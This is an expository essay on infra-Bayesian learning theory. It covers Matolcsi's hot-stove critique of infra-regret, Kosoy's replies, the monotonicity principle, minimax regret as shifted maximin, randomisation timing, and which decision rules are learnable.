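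Suppose an agent touches the stove only on the day after a good day. Nature can make it burn itself only by providing a good day, which means giving up a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 0.1. In the worst case nature never does this, so the agent's infra-regret is zero. But if every day happens to be good, the agent burns its hand every day from the second day on. Its loss of 0.1 a day is still far below the 1 that the law guarantees, so no bound on infra-regret rules out this behaviour.

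Matolcsi illustrates this strange behavior with a story about an agent that has learned that the stove burns and expects everything it cannot model to go badly. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. The agent values these together more than an unburnt hand, so they can't be a trick to make it touch the stove. It has no plan for such luck and thinks, "I might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove."

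More detailed laws reduce the problem. Matolcsi considers a sequence that depends on whether a number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Suppose the good days are those whose numbers are not square-free (4, 8, 9, 12, 16, ...), which make up 39.2 per cent of all days. A simple law, such as "every day divisible by 4 is good", can describe only part of this pattern. If u is the share of days that are good without the law requiring it, and the agent touches the stove on a share s of days, its infra-regret per day is 0.1s − u. To keep this from rising above zero, s can be at most 10u.

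| Days the law requires to be good | Good days left unexplained | Largest share of days on which the agent may touch the stove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Divisible by 4 | 14.2 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Divisible by 4 or 9 | 5.9 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Divisible by 4, 9 or 25 | 3.2 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Divisible by 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 1.9 per cent | 19 per cent |

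The agent therefore needs laws that explain nearly all of its good luck before the guarantee protects its hand. Matolcsi suspects that, in the real world, laws this detailed may be too numerous or too complicated for an agent much smaller than its world.

Ordinary learning theory guarantees even less. In *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), an agent has to predict the digits of the square-free sequence, and each of its hypotheses completely describes a simple machine. None of those machines keeps producing this sequence for long, so an agent with low regret under every hypothesis could still get every digit wrong. If its hypotheses are laws, and one of them fixes every fourth digit, low infra-regret guarantees that it gets at least a quarter of the digits right. Those need not be the digits the law fixes. An agent that always guesses the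 more common digit is right 61 per cent of the time but wrong on every fourth digit.

Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the pattern it can see. Kosoy disagrees, arguing that what matters is how well the agent does overall, and that a wrong guess on a fourth digit might make other digits easier to predict. This argument suits the guessing game, where 61 per cent is a better score than 25, but it suits the stove less well, because the agent gains nothing by burning itself every day.

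### A law about average luck

The most promising repair Matolcsi had heard of was to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most x a day", for many values of x. An agent in a lucky world would find a law that explains its luck. If x matches the true average, every further burn adds to infra-regret, so the agent has to stop touching the stove.

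The word "average" is hard to make precise. A law could require a minimum number of good days in a fixed period, such as ten in every hundred. But good and bad days might come in longer and longer runs, like the flips of the coin for which Laplace's formula failed, and this would break every such law. The agent would again have no law that explains its good days.

The alternative is to average over the agent's whole life, but this makes the law depend on how long the agent lives, while the definition of successful learning holds the laws fixed as the lifespan grows. Matolcsi illustrates the danger with a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by burning itself for half its life, so it would lose a lot by testing if the law is false and by not testing if the law is true. If the stove instead turned things to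 gold after 1,000 burns, a sufficiently long-lived agent could find out with negligible loss.

Matolcsi sees no third way to define the average and concludes that the repair fails. His example shows that an agent cannot accept every law that mentions its lifespan, but not that the average-luck laws are harmful. Never touching the stove is the best policy under all of them, so an agent with only those laws would have nothing to test. The repair lacks a principle that admits these laws and excludes the one about gold.

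### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy first answered that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring. To learn anything, an agent must sometimes test hypotheses under which a painful action is useful. Early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already burned itself many times, and that it was odd that a change in the weather removed the guarantee that it would stop. Exploration explains an occasional burn, but not the daily burns that the first row of the table allows to continue forever.

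Her second reply was that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. The natural candidate is a version of Solomonoff's prior, which gives simpler programs more weight, limited to programs that run quickly. She thinks it fails only because some problems are computationally hard, and that the broad abilities of deep learning suggest something similar works in practice. A richer prior would move the agent down the table. Matolcsi reports a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) that supports rich priors even without laws. If all the even digits of a sequence are the same and the odd digits are arbitrary, a predictor with Solomonoff's full prior eventually predicts the even digits almost perfectly. That predictor is uncomputable, and Matolcsi notes that nobody knew whether the result still held if the even digits were merely more likely to be one value than the other.

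Kosoy's third reply concerned the algorithms that achieve low infra-regret. A natural one acts on the most favourable law that still fits the evidence, as in her own work on bandits. It has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible law makes touching it worthwhile. This holds only if the agent follows a sensible policy for that law, because touching the stove after good days is also optimal in the worst case. To exclude such policies, she proposed a stricter standard:

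1. Add a little noise to the law, so that good days sometimes happen by accident.
2. Find the best policy for the noisy law. Touching the stove after a good day now has a real cost, so the best policy is never to touch it.
3. Let the noise shrink to zero. The policy that remains is "robustly optimal".

She then suggested requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law.

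She soon retracted this, writing that "this desideratum makes no sense". Several laws can be true at once, and they may recommend different policies. Suppose touching the stove after a good day makes the next day good too. Touching it is then worth a loss of 0.1, because it avoids a loss of 1. But the vaguer law, which leaves the rest of the day open, is also true in that world, and its robustly optimal policy is never to touch the stove. No algorithm can converge to both policies.

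A weaker requirement would be for the agent to converge to a robustly optimal policy for some more specific version of a true law. Touching the stove after good days meets this requirement, because it is the best policy under some specific version of the vague law. Kosoy also considered a law under which nothing the agent does affects the rest of its day. Never touching the stove is then the only robustly optimal policy, however specific the law becomes. Expressing this law requires hiding some information from nature, and she was unsure whether the robustness requirement would then be consistent. She guessed that it would be if the agent could randomise in ways that nature cannot see, but the theory could then no longer handle predictors like Omega, who know what the agent will do.

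She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never finish learning that the stove always burns. With a rich enough prior, there is always some possible way that touching it helps. Her conclusion is plausible for rare tests that become rarer over time. But it does not refute Matolcsi's main point that a bound on infra-regret alone cannot distinguish an agent that tests the stove occasionally from one that burns itself whenever the weather is good.

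### Suffering that the agent cannot see

Matolcsi's more disturbing argument about features that an agent never learns concerns the monotonicity principle, under which an agent acts as if no event had negative value. The principle first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy published in 2021 in which an agent cares about which computations run anywhere in the universe, including those that make up people's experiences. Matolcsi argues that the principle follows from planning for the worst and the moral assumption that the badness of identical copies of the same suffering grows more slowly than their number.

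Suppose an agent can create a person who will suffer for a hundred years, and a child will get an ice cream in return. The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so it assumes the worst, that they already contain an enormous number of exact copies of this suffering. If there are 10²⁰ copies and badness grows with the square root of their number, one more adds only a twenty-billionth of the badness of the first. The agent also assumes that the quarks contain no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, since those would be good. The ice cream therefore outweighs the added suffering, and the agent accepts the offer.

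Defenders answer that an agent becomes less pessimistic as it observes that many things are not as bad as they could be. For example, it can see that the chairs in its room are not broken. But the argument is about things the agent cannot observe, and this learning does not help with those.

A prior over laws helps more, as it did with the meteor. If the agent puts even 1 per cent of the weight on a law under which quarks contain no hidden suffering, the new person's suffering counts at a hundredth of its badness, which still far outweighs an ice cream. The agent refuses, although it can never learn from evidence whether 1 per cent was the right weight.

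The original version of physicalism ruled out this answer because every hypothesis derived from a description of the physical world had to allow that every computation might already be running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes this requirement with new definitions, whose mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy. Roughly, they keep only the possibilities in which no more computations run than the physical description requires. A hypothesis can now specify that a certain program is not running, so an agent can treat starting it as bad.

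The new definitions are odd too, because they turn an agent's complete initial ignorance of how computations relate to the physical world into a confident belief that the two are unconnected. Ogren also notes that physicalist agents still have no learning theory. Nobody has defined regret for them in a way that would make learning possible, so there is no counterpart to the bounds that other infra-Bayesian agents satisfy.

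## Is minimax regret only maximin with a different payoff?

Kosoy has pointed out that minimax regret is a form of maximin, because anyone who can apply maximin can also minimise the largest regret by changing the payoffs first. The two rules can still lead to different behaviour, as with the agent that spent every day saying goodbye under maximin but lived a more normal life under minimax regret.

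### Shifting the payoffs

Let B(s) be the welfare of the best available option in state s. The regret of option c is B(s) − w(c, s), so the option with the smallest maximum regret is also the one with the highest value of

min over s of [w(c, s) − B(s)].

Minimax regret applies the maximin formula to w(c, s) − B(s) instead of w(c, s). Adding the same constant K in every state does not change the ranking, so minimax regret is equivalent to adding K − B(s) to every payoff in state s and then applying maximin.

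The two arms in Aryal and colleagues' experiment show what the offsets do. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.7], and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. We set K to 0.8, the highest possible probability. Only the four corner states matter, because the regret of any fixed mixture is convex in the two probabilities and therefore peaks at a corner. The table gives the shifted payoffs.

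| Chances for arms 1 and 2 | Offset | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | 62.5 per cent on arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7625 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6125 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6125 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7625 |
| Worst case | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6125 |

Maximin on the shifted payoffs puts 62.5 per cent of the pulls on arm 2. Subtracting each option's worst shifted payoff from 0.8 gives its largest regret, which is 0.5 for arm 1, 0.3 for arm 2 and 0.1875 for the mixture. In actual payoffs, the mixture guarantees only 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.3625, while arm 2 alone guarantees 0.4.

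An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs can be a list of pairs (m, b), so it could store this problem by letting m hold the chances in a corner state and b the offset. The smallest offset is 0, so the list doesn't need rescaling. But while b in the infra-Bayesian update represents reward that the agent expected from branches the news ruled out, here it corresponds to no reward the agent could receive in any branch.

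The offsets also depend on the menu. If the agent could pull a third arm known to pay half the time, the offset in the first state would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, even though the third arm reveals nothing about the other two. Two agents with the same information can share a credal set, because it describes how the world might be, but they would need different offsets if their menus differed. The reduction therefore moves the menu dependence of minimax regret into the offsets, which look like beliefs.

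Kosoy's observation applies beyond regret. Maximin with suitable offsets can express any demand that the agent's long-run reward reach at least a given level in every environment on a list, where the level may differ between environments. The level could be the best attainable reward minus an allowance, which gives minimax regret, or the reward of some existing policy. In the two-arm example, if reward is measured relative to arm 1, the agent always pulls arm 1, since arm 2 could yield as much as 0.3 less per pull. If it is measured relative to arm 2, the agent always pulls arm 2, and measuring relative to whichever arm is better in each environment gives the 62.5 per cent split.

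So one rule gives three answers, depending only on the benchmark. Kosoy accepts that this generality could be a drawback, since a framework that can express almost any demand constrains an agent very little. She regards the framework as a language for stating demands, and thinks researchers must then prove which ones an agent can meet.

### Does nature see the draw?

The figure of 0.1875 assumes that nature fixes both chances before the agent draws an arm. Nature's choice may depend on the agent's probabilities, since the calculation already uses the worst state against that mixture, but it must not depend on the draw.

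Suppose nature watches the draw and then sets both chances. If arm 1 comes up, it chooses 0.3 and 0.8, for a regret of 0.5. If arm 2 comes up, it chooses 0.7 and 0.4, for a regret of 0.3. With a share δ of the draws on arm 2, the expected regret is

0.5(1 − δ) + 0.3δ = 0.5 − 0.2δ.

At 62.5 per cent this is 0.375, twice the earlier figure. It is lowest when δ is 1, so the agent again pulls arm 2 every time, as under maximin. The two rules agree here because the two ranges are equally wide, so the arm with the higher midpoint also has the higher lower end. In the observational example the ranges have different widths, and a minimax-regret planner who could not hide the draw would give everybody b, while a maximin planner gives everybody a.

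An agent may be unsure whether nature moves before or after the draw. If the agent gives probability q to nature moving after the draw and weights the two worst cases accordingly, the 62.5 per cent split remains best while q is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the agent pulls only arm 2.

For plain maximin, the timing makes no difference on these arms, because both do worst in the same state, 0.3 and 0.4. It matters when the options have different worst states. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, where the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, tossing a coin to choose the colour was worth 0.5. If somebody could swap the balls after the toss, it would be worth 0.4, the same as backing one colour.

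Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, used this coin toss in 1961 to argue against ambiguity aversion, since anyone can hedge by randomising. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the hedge depends on when the toss happens. If the toss comes before the state is determined, the person is left holding one ambiguous bet. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, allow for cases in between. In their model, the person believes that nature has already picked a set of distributions and will pick one distribution from it after the person moves. Suppose nature has already settled whether the chance of red lies in [0.4, 0.5] or in [0.5, 0.6], but not where in that range. In the lower range, a bet on red is worth 0.4 and a bet on black is worth 0.5. In the upper range, the values are reversed. The toss is worth 0.45 in either range,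 so it removes half of the loss from ambiguity.

*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) includes the timing of the toss in its axioms, which give a person reason to prefer the later toss only if both options are ambiguous. This is reasonable for someone who cares about payoffs, but an option with a known payoff can still have an unknown regret. When the current treatment cures half of all patients and the new one cures between 45 and 95 per cent, a minimax-regret planner gives the new treatment to 90 per cent of patients if the state is fixed beforehand. If nature could instead choose the state after each draw, the planner would give it to everyone.

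### Missing outcomes, rivals and predictors

Missing outcomes fit the earlier timing, because whether the patients who took a would have recovered on b does not depend on a random number that the health service generates today. Splitting patients between a and b therefore does hedge against the unknown rates.

Whether randomising helps against a rival depends on what the rival can observe. A smuggler who has studied the patrol's habits but can't see the boat leave faces the same problem as a nature that moves first. A smuggler with a lookout on the quay moves second, so the patrol gains nothing by randomising. Aryal and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. Their mechanism sets the chances at the beginning of each step, but in defending the choice to always pull arm 2, they assume it can lower arm 1's chance when the agent chooses that arm. A mechanism that moves first could do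 that to an agent with predictable habits, but not reliably to one that draws its arm at random.

The bandit problems of Kosoy and Pathak use the later timing, in which the adversary chooses a distribution only after the learner has picked an arm. Kosoy points out that the best arm in hindsight is not well defined there, because nature settles only the result of the arm the agent pulled. The figure of 0.375 above required nature to fix both chances after the draw. If nature fixes only one, B(s) is undefined and regret can't be calculated this way.

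Infra-Bayesian theory can nevertheless represent a private draw if the modeller treats each mixture as a separate action and the result of the draw as part of what the agent observes. A law can then require the random number generator to be fair or allow nature to tamper with it.

A predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities fits neither timing. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, one box visibly holds a small sum and a second, closed box holds a large sum only if a predictor expected the player to take the closed box alone. Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. Their predictor reads the probability p that the agent will take only the closed box, and its accuracy A runs from 0.5, a pure guess, to 1. The expected reward works out as

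11 − 10A + p(20A − 11).

This rises with p whenever A is above 0.55, so above that accuracy the agent should take only the closed box, as their program did. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is $9 for taking only the closed box and $2 for taking both.

A planner who treats the contents of the closed box as the state gets Newcomb's problem wrong under both maximin and minimax regret. Taking both boxes yields $1 more whatever the closed box holds, so it has zero regret, and its worst case is $1, while taking only the closed box could yield nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent does better because its credal set can depend on its policy, which would help a regret-minimising agent just as much. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so their test did not involve ambiguity.

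### Keeping score over many rounds

When the choice repeats, researchers have to decide what to compare the agent's total reward with. The table gives expected totals over 1,000 rounds on the two arms if the chances stay the same.

| Chances for arms 1 and 2 | Better arm every time | Arm 2 every time | 62.5 per cent on arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 400 | 400 | 362.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 800 | 800 | 612.5 |
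| 0.7 and 0.4 | 700 | 400 | 512.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 800 | 800 | 762.5 |

Ordinary regret, measured against the better arm, is at most 300 for arm 2 and 187.5 for the mixture. Infra-regret, measured against the guaranteed 400, is at most zero for arm 2 and, because of the first row, 37.5 for the mixture. The nonzero figures grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so in the long run arm 2 fails by ordinary regret and the mixture fails by infra-regret.

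If nature can reset the chances in every round, no policy avoids ordinary regret that grows in this way. Suppose nature draws the state afresh each round, setting the chances for arms 1 and 2 to 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 0.375, and to 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.625. Past payments then contain no information about the next round. The expected regret per round is 0.375 × 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.625 × 0.3 for arm 2, both equal to 0.1875, so every agent has an expected regret of 187,500 after a million rounds. Each arm pays 0.55 on average, which is more than the guaranteed 0.4 a round, so every agent has negative infra-regret on average.

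Kosoy calls infra-regret a "weaker notion of regret" and presents it as the tradeoff for letting nature respond to the arms in irregular ways. When nature has limited freedom, a learner can sometimes meet the harder standard of competing with the best choice in hindsight. Kosoy and Pathak cite research on smoothed adversaries, which must choose distributions that are not too concentrated on a few outcomes. The learners in that research compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight, and the restriction makes their task as easy as learning from ordinary random samples.

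On the two arms, a learner can even do as well as possible by both standards. Exp3, the adversarial bandit algorithm, falls short of the best single arm by at most about √T, so its infra-regret is also at most about √T. The 62.5 per cent mixture's ordinary regret never averages more than 0.1875 a round, whatever the sequence of states. This regret is a weighted average of the two arms' regrets, so at least one arm also averages 0.1875 or less. Exp3 nearly matches the better arm, so its ordinary regret is at most 0.1875T plus about √T. It achieves this without knowing the ranges, provided nature fixes the chances before each draw.

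Exp3 works only because the agent sees the reward from each pull. Suppose instead that an agent must guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, in each of T rounds. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess but never finds out which guesses were right. If the digit never changes, the agent's regrets for the two possible digits add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) calls such games hopeless, because the observations do not depend on what the agent needs to know.

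No game is hopeless under a definition that the economist Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1999, which compares the learner with the best reward anyone could guarantee across all the possibilities that the signals cannot distinguish. In the guessing game this reward is one half per round, which the agent can match by tossing a coin. For the health service that can only repeat its observational study, it is a recovery rate of 0.30, the same value that infra-regret uses when each law fixes the observable rates and leaves the rest open. Learning is still slower in some of these games than in ordinary bandits, with a shortfall that may have to grow as fast as T^(2/3).

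### Pathak's compromise

Theorists usually require either that regret be low in every environment on a list or that its average under one prior be low. Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the bandit paper, once suggested a standard that uses credal sets but keeps ordinary regret. It takes a credal set of priors over the environments and requires that the largest average regret under any of them be low. This is worst-case regret if the set contains every prior and Bayesian regret if it contains only one.

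In the two corner states that caused the trouble above, the arms pay either 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the agent has only a range for π, the probability of the first state, and minimises the larger of the expected regrets at the two ends of that range. If the range extends to both sides of 0.625, the agent gives 37.5 per cent of its pulls to arm 1 and 62.5 per cent to arm 2, as before. If the whole range lies below 0.625, it pulls only arm 2, and if the whole range lies above, only arm 1. With a range from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, it pulls only arm 2, and its largest expected regret is 0.15. The rule thus lets an agent use a rough opinion about the odds without settling on a single probability.

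Kosoy objected that the proposal does not address non-realisability, where the true environment is missing from the agent's list. A credal set over complete environments can represent doubt about which one is true, but not the possibility that none of them is. If every environment on the list gives the arms fixed chances, so does every mixture of them, and low regret under all these mixtures guarantees nothing in a world where the chances keep changing. Pathak conceded the point, saying that he had lost sight of the original goal.

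The proposal keeps its structure if laws replace complete environments and infra-regret replaces ordinary regret. Kosoy has described such a version, in which the agent has a credal set of priors over laws. Critics had asked why an agent that cannot describe the world should be able to put probabilities on laws, and why it should average over laws while assuming the worst within each. She answered that the list of laws probably contains a coarser but true description of the world, and that the weights mainly allow an agent more regret under complicated laws, which take longer to learn. This explains why the weights should favour simple laws, but not how strongly.

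### Turning the Hurwicz rule into maximin

Kosoy has shown that the Hurwicz rule, with its weight λ on the best case, also reduces to maximin. Her method shrinks the credal set instead of shifting the payoffs:

1. Find the option c* that the Hurwicz rule chooses, and the distribution P* in the credal set under which c* does best.
2. Replace every distribution P in the set with the mixture (1 − λ)P + λP*.
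3. The worst case of any option over the new set is (1 − λ) times its old worst case plus λ times its expected welfare under P*. This can't exceed its Hurwicz score, since P* is at most as good for it as its own best case.
4. For c*, the two are equal. So c* has the highest worst case over the new set.

In the earlier example, the new treatment has a cure rate in [0.45, 0.95] and the current one cures half. With λ = 0.2, the new treatment scores 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55, so the Hurwicz planner adopts it. Moving every rate a fifth of the way towards the most favourable one, 0.95, turns the range into [0.55, 0.95]. A maximin planner with that range also adopts the new treatment.

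Steps 1 and 2 use the solution to the Hurwicz problem, so that problem has to be solved first. The new range also excludes cure rates between 0.45 and 0.55, which the data do not rule out. In Manski's terms, the planner has added an assumption that the evidence does not support, and a different menu or measure of welfare could require a different assumption.

Kosoy's case for the reduction rests on a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the reward function is simple and λ is not close to 1, the shrunken set's description is only slightly longer than the original's, so the change would make little difference to an agent with such a prior. As λ approaches 1, the set shrinks toward the single distribution P*, and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian. If the reward function is complicated, the new prior is biased.

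A commenter doubted that this makes maximin fundamental, and thought the argument instead shows that simplicity priors resemble Hurwicz-like rules, or even justify them. Kosoy replied that she was not defending the Hurwicz rule, only showing that somebody who already accepts it can restate it as maximin with little loss. The commenter seems right that the argument doesn't make maximin the more fundamental of the two rules, since maximin is the Hurwicz rule with λ = 0 and each rule can therefore be restated as the other.

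### Which rules can an agent learn to follow?

Restating minimax regret as maximin with a different payoff settles little, so Kosoy has proposed a test that could separate the two rules. A decision rule passes if an agent who doesn't know at the start which law holds can still end up doing about as well, by the rule's own standard, as someone who knew the law from the beginning.

Suppose we record an agent's next few actions and observations from a random moment in its life. A law and a policy together determine a credal set of distributions over such records. A decision rule is a continuous function D that gives every credal set a score, and the best policy under a law is the one whose credal set scores highest. A class of laws is learnable under D if, as the agent's lifespan grows, a single way of behaving comes as close as we like to the best score under every law in the class.

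Some classes are unlearnable under any sensible rule. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two worlds in which the first move determines whether the agent gets the best or the worst possible result forever. The move that is best in one world is worst in the other, so no policy can do well in both. Kosoy therefore tests the rules on worlds with finitely many situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other whatever nature does. She gives the following results without proofs.

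| Decision rule | Can an agent learn to follow it? |
|---|---|
| Maximin: the lowest expected reward in the set | Yes |
| Hurwicz: a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected reward | Yes |
| Any rule under which enlarging the set never lowers the score | Apparently yes |
| The lowest expected value of one reward plus the lowest expected value of another | Not in general |
| Maximin plus some rule under which enlarging the set never lowers the score | Not in general |

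The rules in the third row amount to assuming that nature cooperates, so Kosoy finds them uninteresting. The fourth row lets nature choose a different distribution for each reward. Suppose nature decides whether the agent gets an apple or a pear each day. The lowest expected number of apples and the lowest expected number of pears are both 0, so their sum is 0, although the agent always gets one fruit. The Hurwicz rule has the form in the last row but passes because it applies the best and worst cases to the same reward.

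Minimax regret does not appear in the table, and in its usual form it can't. The score D depends only on what might happen under the policy the agent follows. If the agent always pulls arm 2, its regret depends on what arm 1 would have paid, but the records contain nothing about arm 1. Shifting the payoffs would make it possible to include regret, but Kosoy stated the test for plain credal sets, which have no offsets. For two arms whose payments the agent can see, Exp3 meets a similar requirement for regret, because its average shortfall approaches the lowest that any mixture can guarantee. That argument requires competing with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which can be impossibly hard when decisions have many steps.

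Kosoy left open whether any rules pass the learnability test other than those that assume a cooperative nature and the Hurwicz family, which includes maximin. Another such rule would give infra-Bayesianism an alternative to planning for the worst. If no other rule passes, maximin would have a new kind of justification, since as far as she knows no axiomatic treatment of choice, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's to Savage's, has used learnability as a condition.
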